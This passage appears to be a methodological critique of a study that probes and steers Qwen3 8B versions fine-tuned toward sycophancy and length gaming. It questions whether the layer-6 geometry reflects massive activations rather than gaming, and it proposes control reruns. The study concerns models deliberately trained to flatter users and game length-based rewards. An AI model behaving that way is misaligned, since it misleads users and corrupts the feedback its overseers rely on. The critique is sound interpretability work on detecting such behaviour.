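The paper also calls layer 6 a bottleneck because its feed-forward matrix maps a wide vector to a narrower one. Every layer has a matrix of that shape, so the shape doesn't explain why the intrinsic dimension falls at layer 6 and recovers at layer 7.

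Massive activations would explain both changes. Sun and colleagues found that the affected coordinates rise together in almost fixed proportions. Averaging over tokens would therefore arrange the prompts along a line in order of length, as in the earlier prompt-length example, and one principal component would explain almost all the variance. The dimension recovers at layer 7 because the researchers recorded each layer's update, and layer 7 adds no massive values.

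The size of the spread is plausible too. A massive value of 10,000 averages to 625 over a prompt of 16 tokens and 250 over one of 40. If half the prompts in a cloud had each length, the standard deviation would be 187.5, close to the reported 197.5.

Prompts with the same number of tokens share a position on this line and differ only in other coordinates, which may be why the estimated dimension stops at about 9 instead of falling to 1. The line also has gaps, because token counts are whole numbers. With a massive value of 10,000, prompts of 10 and 11 tokens lie 91 apart. A neighbour graph could break at such a gap, and each component would then contain prompts of similar length from all three versions. This fits the path that ran through aligned points.

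The probes' perfect accuracy could have the same cause. If fine-tuning slightly changed the proportions between the massive coordinates, the activations for each version's prompts would lie along a different line through the origin. A linear probe can separate two such lines even if they are very close, as long as the other coordinates add little noise.

Massive activations don't fully explain these results. If both kinds of gaming training had mainly changed the size of the massive values, the two shifts would be parallel or opposite, but they are 85.2 degrees apart. The sycophancy direction carries 86.84 per cent of the variance, so it must lie within about 21 degrees of the main axis. The length-gaming direction must then be at least 64 degrees from that axis, so it reflects something else. Massive activations also don't explain why the aligned endpoint was the isolated one in all five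 subsamples, or why local PCA gave a lower rank for length gaming (about 1.5) than for the other two versions (about 2.5).

This explanation also depends on whether the researchers averaged over the prompt's tokens. If the layer-6 results describe final tokens, the first token's massive values can't produce the spread of 197.5. Massive values at closing punctuation might produce it. *House of Cards* reports such values at full stops in Mistral 7B, but there is no direct evidence of them in Qwen3 8B.

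### One mechanism or two

The researchers give three arguments that sycophancy and length gaming use separate mechanisms: the infinite paths, the angle of 85.2 degrees and a failed transfer test. In that test, they trained a probe on two of the versions and applied it to the third. A probe trained to detect length gaming had close to zero accuracy on sycophancy, so it must have classified nearly every activation from the sycophancy version as aligned. We would expect this result if each training run leaves its own trace, whatever the behaviour.

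Elsewhere they argue for a shared mechanism. They report 102 coordinates, spread over two layers, that all shift in the same direction in both gaming versions. This agreement was guaranteed, because they had discarded any coordinate that shifted in opposite directions. The ten highest-ranked coordinates are all at layer 6.

The two arguments also use different scales. The angle was measured in the original units, where a few large coordinates can dominate, while the search for shared coordinates divided the shift in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. Measuring the angle again on standardised activations would show whether the two shifts remain close to perpendicular.

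### Steering

The researchers next changed the model's activations at layer 6 while it generated answers. They either added a multiple of the difference between the aligned and sycophancy centroids or used what they call ablation, which fixes the activations' position along a direction at the aligned average. The table gives the average sycophancy scores.

| Intervention | Aligned | Length gaming | Sycophancy |
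|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.421 |
| Add 25 times the gap | 0.455 | 0.455 | not reported |
| Add 50 times the gap | 0.417 | 0.412 | not reported |
| Ablate the sycophancy direction | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| Ablate the length direction | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

Their best evidence that the direction affects behaviour comes from adding 25 times the gap, which produced a statistically significant increase of about 0.03. They describe the answers as excessively deferential but still grammatical. The step was about 106 units long, roughly half the standard deviation along that direction. They don't report adding a step of the same size in any other direction, so a general disturbance could also be responsible. Adding 50 times the gap made the text collapse into repetition.

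Ablation made the model produce strings of punctuation rather than less sycophantic answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the higher scores are an error by the classifier, which can't handle incoherent text. Because the ablation destroyed the model's language, it can't show that the direction is necessary for sycophancy. The classifier's error also casts doubt on the scores for the hand-written prompts, where the sycophancy version averaged 0.632, about the same as the broken text. Someone would have to read those answers to know what the score means.

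Massive activations may explain the collapse. If the aligned average came from whole prompts, it includes a share of the first token's massive value, which ordinary tokens lack. Fixing every generated token at that average would add a large vector to each one, perhaps as large as the step of 50 gaps that also broke the text. However, the researchers write that setting the position to zero also causes collapse, though they give no results for that version. This counts against the explanation, because setting the position to zero should be harmless if ordinary tokens are already near zero.

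The published analysis reports that ablating random directions had no effect, but a random direction carries on average only about 0.02 per cent (1/4,096) of the variance, compared with 87 per cent for the sycophancy direction. A fairer control would be a high-variance direction from a model with no gaming training.

In a separate test, the analysis shifted stored activations by half a standard deviation, about 23 times the real gap, and the probe then classified every one as sycophantic. Any linear probe with positive weight on the direction will do this after a large enough shift, so the result describes the probe and not the model's behaviour.

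The researchers acknowledge that the gaming behaviours are deliberately exaggerated, that a fixed direction captures only part of the computation, and that suppressing a behaviour in a controlled test doesn't prove that the same features are necessary elsewhere. They studied only one model family and recommend treating the work as a method instead of a universal diagnostic. These caveats limit how widely the findings apply, but they don't address whether the layer-6 pattern comes from gaming.

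### Reruns that would decide

The cheapest tests need no new training. The table gives the result to expect from each under the two explanations.

| Test at layer 6 | If massive activations cause the pattern | If gaming training causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original Qwen3 model on the same prompts | Dimension still falls | Dimension stays near 25 |
| Leave the first token out of the average | Dimension stays near 25 | Dimension still falls |
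| Plot the first principal component against 1 divided by prompt length | Close to a straight line | No clear relation |

If the versions are still somewhat separated after the second test, the researchers should recompute SW2 with equal sample sizes and compare it with a null distribution built by swapping labels within each prompt. For the graph, they should list every component by version and prompt length, and use pairs of real activations as endpoints.

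Leaving the first token out of the analysis removes its direct contribution, but later tokens can still attend to it, so a rerun at later layers would need an intervention while the model is running. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in Llama 3 8B, removing the feed-forward update from the first token at the layer where massive activations appear. An entropy measure of how widely the activations spread over directions then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

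Testing the effect of gaming requires new training runs. All versions should have the same settings, with several random seeds each. The comparison also needs a control pair like Zolfaghari's, trained on data unrelated to sycophancy or length.

The new versions also need to differ in behaviour on a test that can detect the difference. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël measured how often a model sides with the user in a forced choice. Compressing the dominant direction of one feed-forward weight matrix lowered that rate, and Noël traces sycophancy to a single such matrix in ten of eleven open models. One layer may therefore matter for sycophancy in Qwen3 too. A forced-choice test before any geometric measurement would show whether the sycophancy version is sycophantic. Repeating the test while steering along the sycophancy direction, and then by the same distance along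 other directions, would show whether the sycophancy direction controls the behaviour.
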